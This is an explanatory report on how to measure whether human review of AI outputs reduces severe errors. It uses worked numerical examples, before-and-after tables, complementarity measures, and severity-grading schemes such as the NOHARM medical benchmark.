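# Measuring whether human review improves AI outputs when the worst errors matter most

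## Why an average can misjudge a human reviewer

In human review of AI, a person checks an AI system's output before it takes effect, as when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis or an editor reads a draft reply. Organisations adopt review as a safeguard, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) hold in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that such oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. But according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), most safety evaluations either test the person and the AI separately or reduce their joint work to a single figure such as average performance. An average can favour a reviewer who is worse at preventing serious harm.

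Suppose an analyst asks an AI for a brief giving last quarter's revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and a colleague checks it before it goes to a client. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, uses a similar brief and counts looking up one figure as 3 minutes and an error that slips through as 10 hours. (The checker in that experiment was an AI model, but these values are just as reasonable for a person.) The colleague could spend the time improving the prose, which would make every brief read a little better, or looking up the figures, which would leave most briefs unchanged but occasionally stop a wrong profit figure from reaching the client.

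### The terms

An *output* is one thing the AI produces that a person may check, which here is one brief. The *reviewer* is the person who sees the output and may accept, edit or reject it before it takes effect. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an error is, with zero meaning no error. The *mean error*, or mean loss, is the sum of the losses divided by the number of outputs.

A *severe error* is an error at or above a level of harm that the evaluator fixes before examining the data. An evaluator who set that level after seeing the results could choose one that favours a particular reviewer. The *tail* is the small share of outputs with the largest losses, such as the worst 1%. Even a batch of outputs with no severe errors has a tail.

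A *rescue* occurs when review removes a severe AI error or makes it minor. Review can also introduce a severe error that was absent from the AI's output, which is called a *reviewer-made error*. For example, the colleague makes one by "correcting" a right figure to last year's figure, if the resulting harm is large enough. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases, so counting only rescues would overstate how much the reviewer helps.

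### Two reviewers and one average

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 990 have a loss of 5 and 10 have a loss of 100. The evaluator sets the threshold for a severe error at 50. The mean loss is (990 × 5 + 10 × 100) / 1,000 = 5.95.

Reviewer A cuts the loss on every ordinary output from 5 to 4 but misses all ten severe errors. Reviewer B leaves the ordinary outputs unchanged and reduces the loss on eight of the ten severe errors to 5. Neither reviewer introduces a severe error.

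| | Ordinary outputs | Outputs at loss 100 | Total loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 990 at loss 5 | 10 | 5,950 | 5.95 |
| With Reviewer A | 990 at loss 4 | 10 | 4,960 | 4.96 |
| With Reviewer B | 998 at loss 5 | 2 | 5,190 | 5.19 |

A has the better mean, although B removed 80% of the severe errors and A removed none. A's 990 small corrections each reduced the loss by one point, for a total of 990 points. B removed eight severe errors, which reduced the loss by 95 points each, for a total of 760. Even a reviewer who removed all ten severe errors and changed nothing else would leave every output at a loss of 5, and the resulting mean of 5.00 would still be worse than A's.

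A similar reversal occurs in real data. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses with two AI models at sorting children by urgency, and scored each decision by its distance from the correct level on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level triage scale. The nurses had a lower mean error than the model Grok 3 (0.49 levels against 0.58), but they identified only 37.2% of the critical patients, while Grok 3 identified 97.7%. The nurses worked without the AI, so the study doesn't test human review. It also involves false alarms, which the invented example did not. About 63% of the patients Grok 3 flagged as critical were not critical. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on the harm from false alarms and from missed critical patients, and the mean error doesn't measure either harm.

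### When the average is adequate

If a loss of 100 really is twenty times as bad as a loss of 5, and an improvement from 5 to 4 really is worth one ninety-fifth of a rescue, then A prevented more harm than B, and the average ranks them correctly. A risk-neutral decision-maker, meaning one who is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same expected loss, should then keep A. The result looks wrong because most people do not believe the numbers. They read "loss 5" as a clumsy sentence and "loss 100" as a disaster, and they don't think any number of slightly better sentences makes up for a disaster.

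For the brief about the three companies, an average is enough to decide whether checking is worthwhile. Looking up all nine figures takes 27 minutes, and an escaped error wastes 600 minutes. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that checking everything saves time on average when the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. At an error rate of 6%, checking a hundred briefs would take 2,700 minutes, and a perfect check would prevent 3,600 minutes of wasted time. If ten hours is all that an escaped error wastes, and it does no other harm, the average already accounts for the worst cases and they need no special measure.

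When there are many outputs and their errors are independent, the total loss will be close to the mean loss per output times the number of outputs, so even a cautious organisation can plan around the mean, much as an insurer does. The mean is a poor guide when the AI repeats one mistake across many outputs at once, or when a single error could close the business.

### Where the verdict goes wrong

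The most likely problem is that the loss assigned to severe errors understates their harm. B would have a lower mean loss than A if each severe error had a loss above 128.75 instead of 100, with everything else unchanged. That is an increase of less than 30%, and few evaluators could justify an estimate of severe harm that precisely. If the true loss were 1,000, the means would be 13.96 with A and 6.99 with B. Rating scales tend to understate severe harm because they have a maximum. On the triage scale, an error can't exceed four levels, whatever happens to the patient, and a one-level error counts the same for a critically ill child as for a child with a sprain.

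Counting every error equally is a cruder version of the same fault. In the running example, all 1,000 outputs contain some error both before and after review, whichever reviewer does the work, so a plain error count would be useless. Wang (2026) notes in *ERRORQUAKE* that a wrong date and an invented court ruling each add one to an AI model's error count. Wang had the answers of 21 openly downloadable language models to 10,000 factual questions graded for severity from 0 to 4. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate, 58.6%, but towards the severe end DeepSeek's errors became rarer much more slowly. In the fitted upper tail, the number of errors at or above a given severity fell about 4.5-fold with each further point for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13-fold for Ministral-14B.

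It is less certain how common such pairs are. When AI judges did the grading, Wang found that 31 of 210 pairs had nearly equal error rates but clearly different slopes. Human grading gave 85, but the raters saw only about 35 answers from each of 15 models, so the lower number seems safer to rely on. Another summary of the tail, based on the share of errors that reached severity 3, hardly agreed with the slope (a rank correlation of 0.13), so two models can evidently differ in their worst errors in more than one way.

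Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, quoted in Frueh's *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), contrasts machine learning's interest in average-case accuracy with safety engineers' worry about the worst case. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that a leading image classifier is right 97% of the time on a standard test, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is one error in a billion. It also finds that machine-learning components rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. An evaluator who scores a human reviewer by average accuracy may discount rare events too.

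Even with a perfect set of losses, there is still a reason to distrust the mean, because some people want to avoid disasters more than the expected losses alone would imply. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference, between two risks with the same expected number of deaths, for the one whose outcomes are less spread out. In an example it takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one problem will certainly kill 200 people and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million, so the expected toll is 200 either way. Sunstein would deal with the possible catastrophe first, because he thinks losing 200 million people is far more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

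It is doubtful that the public shares this aversion to catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 survey results. In 13 of them, respondents preferred to accept the chance of the larger disaster, and in only three were they catastrophe-averse. The questions were hypothetical and their framing changed the answers considerably, so this is weak evidence about what people would want from a hospital or a bank. But it is enough that an evaluator can't simply assume the public wants disasters to be given extra weight.

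### Repair the loss, or report the tail separately

One response is to keep averaging, but to average numbers that reflect the real harm, including any extra weight the decision-maker puts on disasters. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes the standard method. Expected loss is useful to someone who cares about averages but insufficient for someone who is risk-averse. A utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, can include the person's attitude to risk, and the best choice is then the one with the highest expected utility. Some proposals for regulating large accidents do this by raising the number of deaths to a power above 1 before averaging. In the running example, raising every loss to the power 1.2 is enough to make B the better choice, with a mean of 7.39 compared with 7.74 for A.

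This approach is attractive because it makes a trade-off explicit. Someone has to decide how many clumsy sentences are as bad as one disaster, then apply the same rate to every reviewer. The National Academies suggest a similar approach when they ask for test data that quantify the severity of harm in each scenario, with risk defined as harm multiplied by probability.

A mean adjusted for severity depends on severity figures that nobody knows well, and a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell how much of it is guesswork. There is also a philosophical difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two people who both prefer one cup of coffee to a coin-flip between none and two. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first, but wants a guaranteed minimum. A curved utility function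 describes the first person correctly but misdescribes the second, who is cautious about the gamble itself. Using curvature to explain all of a person's caution also has awkward consequences. Someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

The alternative is to leave the mean as it is and report the tail separately. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) gave the classic argument for this in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They rejected the formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They defined risk as the whole curve that gives the probability of each level of damage or worse, which the mean cannot replace. A's work doesn't change the severe end of that curve, while B's lowers the chance of a loss of 100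 from 1% to 0.2%.

An average can hide the cases where AI help does harm, as a study of nurses shows. According to AI Frontiers, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses assessed ten past intensive-care cases with and without AI help. With it, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten predictions were of the first kind and one in ten of the second. Even with the least favourable figures, a 53% gain and a 120% loss, the average would be a gain of about 36%. A manager who saw only that average would not know that AI help had made the nurses' assessments much worse in one case in ten.

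Separate reporting also keeps the estimate of a risk apart from the preferences of whoever must act on it, as Paté-Cornell recommends. A cautious hospital and a risk-neutral one can read the same two numbers and decide differently. But the two numbers can favour different reviewers, as they do here, and then someone must still trade one against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports critics' objections to doing this by a rule that departs from expected utility: it can lead people to make plans they will later want to abandon, and even to refuse free information. Considering only the tail would also ignore A's 990 small improvements, which are worth something.

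An average should probably weight each error by its severity, but it can be trusted only as far as those weights can. When the severity figures are firm, as with the hours lost to a wrong figure in a brief, a mean will usually do. When they are guesses, and changing one of them by 30% would reverse the choice of reviewer, the evaluator should also report the severe errors separately, even after estimating their severity as carefully as possible.

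The evaluator then has to settle several questions in order. What would have happened to the same outputs without the review? How much harm does each kind of error do, and at what level is an error severe? Is the mean harm enough to base the decision on, or is a measure of the tail also needed? Which cases should the reviewer see, and how many, for severe errors to appear often enough to measure? The evaluator can then decide whether the harm that the review prevents is worth the time it takes and the errors it adds.

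## Comparing each output before and after review

The effect of a review is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened if the AI's output had been used unreviewed. Nobody observes the unreviewed outcome for a reviewed output, so the evaluator has to reconstruct it. The running example lists that outcome in the row for the AI alone. In practice, evaluators can reconstruct it in several ways, which differ in what they can show.

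### Saving the output before review

The easiest way to make this comparison is to save each output just before the reviewer opens it, then grade both versions against the same standard. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues did this with 217 notes dictated by doctors in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018). Software produced a draft, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. The researchers kept the note from every stage and compared each version with their own transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note. They found at least one such error in 138 of the software's drafts, 32 of the notes edited by the transcriptionist, and 17 of the notes signed by the doctor.

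The standard here was the recording, not the version the doctor signed. If the evaluator treats the final version as correct, the reviewer is right by definition, which would be a serious mistake in some settings. In *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which AI models and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. The AI was right in nearly half of the disagreements. They recommend that someone adjudicate each disagreement.

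Graders should also not know which version they are reading, since a grader who expects review to help may grade the reviewed version more leniently. Shuffling the versions and hiding the tracked changes mostly conceals which is which, although a reviewer's style may still reveal it. Having more than one grader helps catch errors that one would miss. In the dictation study, each of two annotators missed about 22% of the errors that the other found.

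A log of edits is a weaker record, though it is often the only one an organisation has. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the finished notes for 200 patient visits and classified 713 edited passages, of which 27% involved medication. This helps show where clinicians think the drafts fall short. But the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. They also did not check whether the drafts, the edits or the finished notes were correct, so any given edit could have corrected an error, introduced one or reflected personal preference.

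Errors that nobody notices leave no edit. In one of the notes that Zhou and colleagues examined, the doctor had dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back, so a log would show no change to that line. For the same reason, Poursoltan and colleagues warn that light editing may mean either that the draft was accurate or that the reviewer hardly looked.

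Grading both versions, even when done well, measures only the errors in the output, and some of those errors would have done no harm. The client might have spotted the wrong profit figure, or a pharmacist might have queried the prescription. It can also be unclear which draft to save for the comparison if the reviewer has gone back and forth with the AI several times. The relevant draft is the one the organisation would have used if it had assigned no reviewer.

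### Randomising which outputs get a review

An evaluator who wants to measure the harm itself can send a random selection of outputs to a reviewer and use the rest unreviewed. With enough outputs, the two groups should differ only in whether they were reviewed, so a difference in the harm that follows is the effect of the review, after allowing for errors that later checks would have caught.

Each output in this design is either reviewed or not, so the evaluator cannot tell how review affected any particular output. If severe errors fall from ten per thousand outputs to six, the reviewers may have corrected four and introduced none, or corrected eight and introduced four. The design also lets severe errors reach real people, which will often rule it out. A safer option is silent deployment, Poursoltan and colleagues' term for running the AI in the background and recording its outputs without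 showing them to anyone. That measures the AI's own errors but not how reviewers respond to them.

Sometimes a decision prevents us from seeing the outcome we need to judge it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied a Wisconsin court where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or requires cash bail. If the judge requires bail, nobody learns whether the person would have committed a crime if released on a signature. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. It would also arise for a reviewer who blocks payments that look fraudulent, because nobody would learn whether a blocked payment was legitimate.

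In the court trial, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of cases. The judge can err by releasing someone who goes on to offend, which the researchers can observe, or by requiring bail from someone who would not have offended, which they can't. But random assignment makes the share of people who would not have offended about the same in cases with and without the recommendation. This unknown share enters both error rates equally, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one rate from the other. They can measure how much the recommendation changed the judge's error rate without knowing the rate in either group. For the algorithm alone, they could calculate only upper and lower bounds, because it never made the final decision and its advice to release someone often went untested.

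The trial randomised whether the judge received the AI's advice, and the judge decided every case. It therefore tests whether the advice improves the judge's decisions, not whether the judge's review improves the AI's outputs.

### Adding people who work without the AI

Neither saved drafts nor randomised review shows how well people would do the work on their own. An evaluator can measure this by having reviewers answer each case before they see the AI's answer. All seven datasets in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) come from experiments of this form, which record the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final answer for every case. However, reviewers who have already committed to an answer may be more sceptical of the AI's, so the results may overstate how well review works in an office where reviewers open the AI's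 draft first.

The alternative is a separate group of people who never see the AI's output. That group must resemble the reviewers in everything else, which is hard to ensure. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, took the most common answer among several raters as the human answer. On one dataset, leftover data from an earlier collection gave the unaided group about seven answers per question, compared with about three in the groups with AI help. The most common answer is more accurate when more people contribute, so the extra answers made the unaided group look better than it was and reversed the apparent effect of AI help. The researchers removed the extra answers, but they caution that their records do not show whether people were assigned to the groups at random.

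Leaving out a comparison group can be just as misleading. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who had no AI help with people who saw an AI's prediction, with or without an explanation. Seeing the prediction improved their accuracy, but adding an explanation produced no significant further improvement. The paper notes that, without the group who saw only the prediction, crediting the explanations would have been a "reasonable but flawed inference".

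Having the same people work with the AI on some cases and without it on others saves money, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026) argue in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that people's habits carry over from one case to the next. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with this carryover. They divide the total effect of AI help into an *immediate effect*, when a person first receives it, and a *habituation effect*, the further change once the person has had it on every case. Suppose AI help prevents five severe errors per thousand cases at first, but growing complacency later adds eight. The result of a one-day trial would be five fewer severe errors per thousand, although the total effect is three more.

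Wang and Baiocchi also define a *skilling effect*, which compares people who have lost access to the AI with people who never had it. If relying on the AI has weakened people's skills, using them as the unaided group makes human work look worse than it would have been if they had never had the AI. They recommend randomly assigning people to have the AI throughout, never have it, or start or stop using it at different times.

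### The before-and-after table

After graders mark both versions, each output falls into one of four cells. Suppose we add a Reviewer C to the running example. Like B, C fixes eight of the ten outputs with severe errors, but C also breaks four sound ones, raising their loss from 5 to 100.

| Reviewer C | Severe error after review | No severe error after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error before review | 2 (missed) | 8 (rescued) | 10 |
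| No severe error before review | 4 (reviewer-made) | 986 (sound throughout) | 990 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

With 8 rescues and 4 reviewer-made errors, the number of outputs with severe errors falls by 4. The severe-error rate falls from 1.0% to 0.6%, and the mean loss after review is (994 × 5 + 6 × 100) / 1,000 = 5.57.

B and C both have a *rescue rate*, the share of the AI's severe errors that they rescue, of 80%, yet C ends up with three times as many severe errors as B. The rescue rate covers only the 10 outputs in the top row of the table, not the 990 in the row below. C broke only four of those 990 sound outputs, or 0.4%, but that cancelled half of its rescues. If C had broken eight, or 0.8%, the review would not have reduced the severe-error rate.

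Suppose the AI makes severe errors in a share *p* of its outputs, and the reviewer fixes a share *r* of those outputs but introduces severe errors into a share *b* of the others. Review lowers the severe-error rate only if *r* × *p* is greater than *b* × (1 − *p*). As the AI improves, the reviewer has to be more careful about what to change. If the AI made severe errors in only 0.1% of its outputs, a reviewer who fixed 80% of them would still raise the severe-error rate by introducing severe errors into more than about 0.08% of the rest.

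Reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. In one of the datasets that Campagner and colleagues analyse, radiologists diagnosed knee scans with a simulated AI. They corrected 203 of its 306 wrong answers but overturned 249 of its 1,242 right ones, so the final answers contained 46 more errors than the AI's. These counts include errors of every severity, but the same calculation can be applied to the worst errors alone.

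Totals before and after review are not enough to fill in the table's four cells. When doctors signed the dictated notes, the number with clinically significant errors fell from 32 to 17. The doctors could have corrected 15 notes and added no new errors, or corrected 20 and added errors to five others, and Zhou and colleagues' published table does not show which. An evaluator who has both versions of every output should report all four cells.

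When long outputs contain several errors, it is better to count individual errors as well as whole outputs. The software's drafts in that study contained an average of 2.2 clinically significant errors per note. If a reviewer corrects one severe error but overlooks another, the note has improved but still counts as missed. A note also counts as missed if the reviewer removes one severe error and introduces a different one.

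### Better than the AI, or better than both

The table shows whether review improves on the AI alone, and C's does. A separate question is whether the person and the AI together do better than the better of the two alone, which is what researchers mean by *complementarity*. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, measure it by the *gross complementarity gain*, which is the smaller standalone loss minus the joint loss:

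gain = min(human loss, AI loss) − joint loss

They define it for cases where the pair achieves complementarity, so the gain is positive. The same subtraction gives a negative number when the pair falls short.

Suppose a person working without the AI would make severe errors on four of the same 1,000 cases, with a loss of 100 each, and would have a loss of 5 on each of the others. The mean loss would be 5.38. Evaluators can then calculate the gain using either the mean loss or the number of severe errors.

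| | Mean loss | Gain in mean loss | Severe errors | Gain in severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.95 | | 10 | |
| Human alone | 5.38 | | 4 | |
| AI with Reviewer A | 4.96 | 0.42 | 10 | −6 |
| AI with Reviewer B | 5.19 | 0.19 | 2 | 2 |
| AI with Reviewer C | 5.57 | −0.19 | 6 | −2 |

C improves on the AI, but the person working alone would have done better. A achieves complementarity on mean loss, but the number of severe errors is six higher than if the person had worked alone.

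The right comparison depends on what the organisation would do without review. If it would use the outputs unchecked, the baseline is the AI alone, and by that measure C's review prevents some harm. If it could have people do the work without the AI, it should also compare the reviewed outputs with those people's unaided work. The radiologists' final answers were slightly more accurate than their first answers (77% against 76%) but less accurate than the AI's (80%). A hospital that compared only the radiologists' first and final answers would have found a small improvement and missed that the AI alone was more accurate.

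Complementarity is also a purely relative standard. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a poor AI and an unskilled person can achieve it by performing less badly together than either does alone, while nobody can achieve it with a flawless AI.

Averages over a group of people can also mislead, as *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) explains. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time. Half the people are right 50% of the time alone and copy the AI, and the other half are right 80% of the time alone and ignore it. On average, people are right 65% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, which is also better than the AI alone. Yet nobody does better than the better of their own judgement and the AI's. An experiment that puts different people in each group cannot identify which individuals gain, although it can sometimes establish that at least a certain share of them do.

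### What a perfect chooser could gain

How much complementarity is possible depends on whether the person and the AI fail on different cases. Shi and colleagues define the *opportunity* as the share of cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong, and the *risk* as the share where the human is wrong and the AI is right. Now imagine a perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either of them has given it. If *S* is the share of cases where both are right, then:

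- AI accuracy = *S* + risk
- human accuracy = *S* + opportunity
- perfect chooser's accuracy = *S* + opportunity + risk

The perfect chooser is therefore more accurate than the AI by the opportunity and more accurate than the human by the risk. Its gain over the better source is the smaller of these two amounts. If the AI is more accurate than the human, the risk must be larger than the opportunity, so the gain is the opportunity. If the human is more accurate, the gain is the risk.

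The same analysis works for severe errors if the evaluator replaces "wrong" with "contains a severe error" and "right" with "contains no severe error". In the running example, suppose the AI also makes a severe error on one of the four cases where the human does. The severe opportunity is then nine cases in a thousand, and the severe risk is three. A perfect chooser would leave one severe error, three fewer than the human alone, and this gain equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. Reviewer B left two severe errors, achieving two-thirds of that gain.

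The same derivation works for losses. The opportunity becomes the sum of the differences between the AI's loss and the human's, over the cases where the human's is lower, divided by the total number of cases. Here it is 9 × 95 / 1,000 = 0.855, and the risk is 3 × 95 / 1,000 = 0.285. The chooser's mean loss is 5.095, which is 0.285 below the human's. Calculating the opportunity for severe errors separately is useful because a large overall opportunity may come entirely from fixing clumsy sentences.

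The two error rates are not enough to calculate any of these quantities. If the human's four severe errors had all fallen on cases where the AI also made one, the severe risk would be zero and even a perfect chooser could not improve on the human. Shi and colleagues measure this overlap by the *excess joint error*, the share of cases where both are wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. If the accuracies stay fixed, each increase in the excess joint error reduces the opportunity and the risk by the same amount. Some overlap seems likely for severe errors, since a case that is hard for the AI may well be hard for a person too.

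An opportunity may also not lead to a rescue, because a person who would have answered correctly unaided may accept the AI's wrong answer after seeing it. Shi and colleagues therefore measure people's accuracy separately on the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. AI help can raise overall accuracy while making people less accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong, where they are needed.

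The perfect chooser is a demanding benchmark because real reviewers cannot always know which answer is right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate a less demanding one in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. Their ideal decision-maker sees both judgements and knows how often each combination has occurred with each outcome, but does not know the correct answer in the current case. The evaluator chooses the payoffs, so they can penalise severe errors as heavily as the harm warrants.

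But a reviewer can also do better than the perfect chooser, who can only pick one of the two answers. The colleague checking the brief can look up the profit figure and correct it, even if they would also have got it wrong working alone. In another of Campagner and colleagues' datasets, on bowel lesions, the final diagnosis was right in 245 of the 1,371 cases where the doctor's first answer and the AI's were both wrong.

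## Grading how severe an error is

In the running example, severe errors had a loss of 100 and ordinary ones a loss of 5, with no explanation of where the numbers came from. For a forecast, the evaluator can calculate the loss from the distance between the forecast and the outcome. There is no such distance for medical advice, a visit note or a decision to leave a post online, so people have to judge how much harm each error could do.

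### From a list of errors to a grade

Grading starts with a list of the errors the AI could make. The physicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2024 pilot of software that drafts notes from patient visits, looked for four types: accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (invented content) and bias. These types help a grader search a note, but errors of the same type can differ in severity. An invented detail, for example, can be trivial or fatal. So the physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do to the patient if nobody corrected it.

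Grades are easier to apply when they describe consequences. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* (Cooper, Williams and colleagues, 2018) sets out the World Health Organization's five levels, which run from no harm to death. Mild harm is minimal or short-lived and needs little or no treatment. Moderate harm needs more treatment or a longer hospital stay, or does lasting damage. Severe harm needs a life-saving or other major intervention, shortens life or causes major lasting damage.

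Even scales that use the same words can define them differently. Cooper and colleagues found 21 severity scales in research on primary care. Of those designed for primary care, four classified a hospital admission as severe harm and two as moderate, so two studies could report different severe-error rates for identical errors. Only six of the 21 included psychological harm. The researchers wrote a new scale and tested it on random batches of 100 incident reports, revising the definitions until they agreed on them. On their scale, a few hours of observation in an emergency department is moderate harm and a stay in intensive care is severe.

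Outside medicine, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates 13 kinds of harm separately, each from negligible to catastrophic, so the grader doesn't have to compare financial harm with physical injury. An evaluator who wants a single loss value for each output still has to make that comparison.

Several experts should grade each error without seeing one another's grades, because when severe errors are rare, the moderate errors that one person mislabels as severe can outnumber them. Suppose there are 100 severe errors and 2,000 moderate ones, and each grader recognises a severe error 80% of the time and wrongly calls a moderate one severe 10% of the time. A single grader would label 280 errors severe, and 200 of those labels would be wrong. If three graders make their mistakes independently and the majority decides, they would label about 90 of the severe errors correctly and mislabel 56 moderate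 ones as severe. If all three must agree, they would mislabel only about two moderate errors but miss nearly half of the severe ones.

Some disagreements between raters are only misreadings. The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, developed in the 1980s to judge when a medical treatment is worth giving, has a way to find them. Panel members first rate each treatment alone. They then meet to see how the ratings were spread and discuss the differences. Afterward they rate again individually, with no pressure to reach a consensus (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001, *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*). Discussion should clear up disagreements that came from fatigue or misunderstanding, and the ones that remain are probably real.

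An output may also contain several errors. Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, tested an AI model on simulated doses of a drug that prevents transplant rejection. They classed each output by its worst error but also counted every error. After they rewrote the model's instructions, outputs with a potentially harmful error fell from 40 to 3 out of 288, while rounding errors rose from 7 to 32. Adding the two counts gives a fall from 47 to 35, which badly understates the improvement. For ten of the rounding errors, no standard dose would have fallen within the prescribed range.

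The last step is to define the severe level, and preferably the response to it, before seeing any results. Azmi, Abdul Jalal and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial*, did this for a chatbot that tells patients how to prepare for a colonoscopy. A single critical error, meaning advice that could directly cause physical harm, immediately suspends that part of the chatbot. A major error is one that could spoil the preparation, and the team must find and correct the cause if such errors appear in 1% or more of the sessions it audits over two weeks. But the protocol's examples of critical and major errors both involve mistimed laxatives, so graders could still disagree about which grade applies. Trying the definitions on sample errors, as Cooper and colleagues did, would expose such overlap early.

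### How the NOHARM benchmark scores medical advice

The most complete example of these steps is NOHARM, a benchmark built from questions that doctors had sent to specialists (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, *First, do NOHARM*, 2025). The 2026 version has 100 cases in ten specialties, with ten variants of each case. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wants to continue treatment. A stronger AI answer is to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist, while a weaker one is to go ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication.

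To list the possible errors, the researchers asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations in every case. This produced 17,278 options, which they merged into 4,249. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option without seeing one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings. In the original RAND/UCLA method, a 1 means that the expected harms of a treatment greatly outweigh its benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. Wu and colleagues joined that scale to the WHO's harm levels:

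| Rating | What counts as an error | Harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | leaving the action out | severe | 24 |
| 8 | leaving the action out | moderate | 8 |
| 7 | leaving the action out | mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | neither | none | 1/3 |
| 3 | recommending the action | mild | 1 |
| 2 | recommending the action | moderate | 8 |
| 1 | recommending the action | severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe. Otherwise it drops one level, so an error rated 9, 9 and 8 counts as moderate. Wu and colleagues chose this strict rule because judgements of severe harm are noisy and carry the most weight, so the benchmark probably undercounts severe errors.

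The weights enter two measures. *Weighted precision* is the share of the AI's recommendations, by weight, that the experts consider appropriate. *Weighted recall* is the share of the appropriate actions, by weight, that the AI recommends. An action that the AI only partly covers, such as the right drug at the wrong dose, earns half credit. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

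Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, with weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1. The AI recommends all but the first and adds one mildly inappropriate action, with a weight of 1. Its weighted precision is 10/11 and its weighted recall is 10/34. A reviewer could then make either of two corrections:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Reviewer deletes the inappropriate action | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
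| Reviewer adds the missing action | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Without weights, the AI's answer would score 0.75, and either correction would raise it by a similar amount.

This design suits studying review because the experts grade the options once, before anyone produces an answer. The same grades then apply to the AI's draft and the reviewed version, so the experts can't favour either. Software only has to match each answer to one of the graded options. In matching answers, the software agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

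This measure has two weaknesses for measuring the worst errors. First, precision covers only recommendations that match the list, so a dangerous recommendation that none of the eight models made would not lower the score. An evaluator could fix this by sending unmatched recommendations to experts for grading. Second, recall is a share within each case, and every case counts equally, so missing the only important action in a trivial case can lower the score as much as missing it in a life-threatening one. The share of cases with a severe error, which Wu and colleagues report separately, avoids this problem. It ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the AI models.

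### What is missing from the output

Suppose the brief about the three companies gives all nine figures correctly but leaves out that one company has warned it may default on its loans. The colleague could look up every figure and find nothing to correct. An *error of omission* like this is hard to catch because a reviewer reads only what was included.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that reviewing an AI's legal draft cannot be enough, even in principle. A lawyer can check a fabricated citation or a misquoted source against the record, but nothing in the draft points to a controlling case that the AI failed to mention, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. This conclusion seems too strong for some outputs. If a brief should contain nine figures, anyone can notice that there are only eight, and a specialist may already know the missing case. But the argument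 is persuasive for open-ended work reviewed by non-specialists, which is often the work organisations want AI to do.

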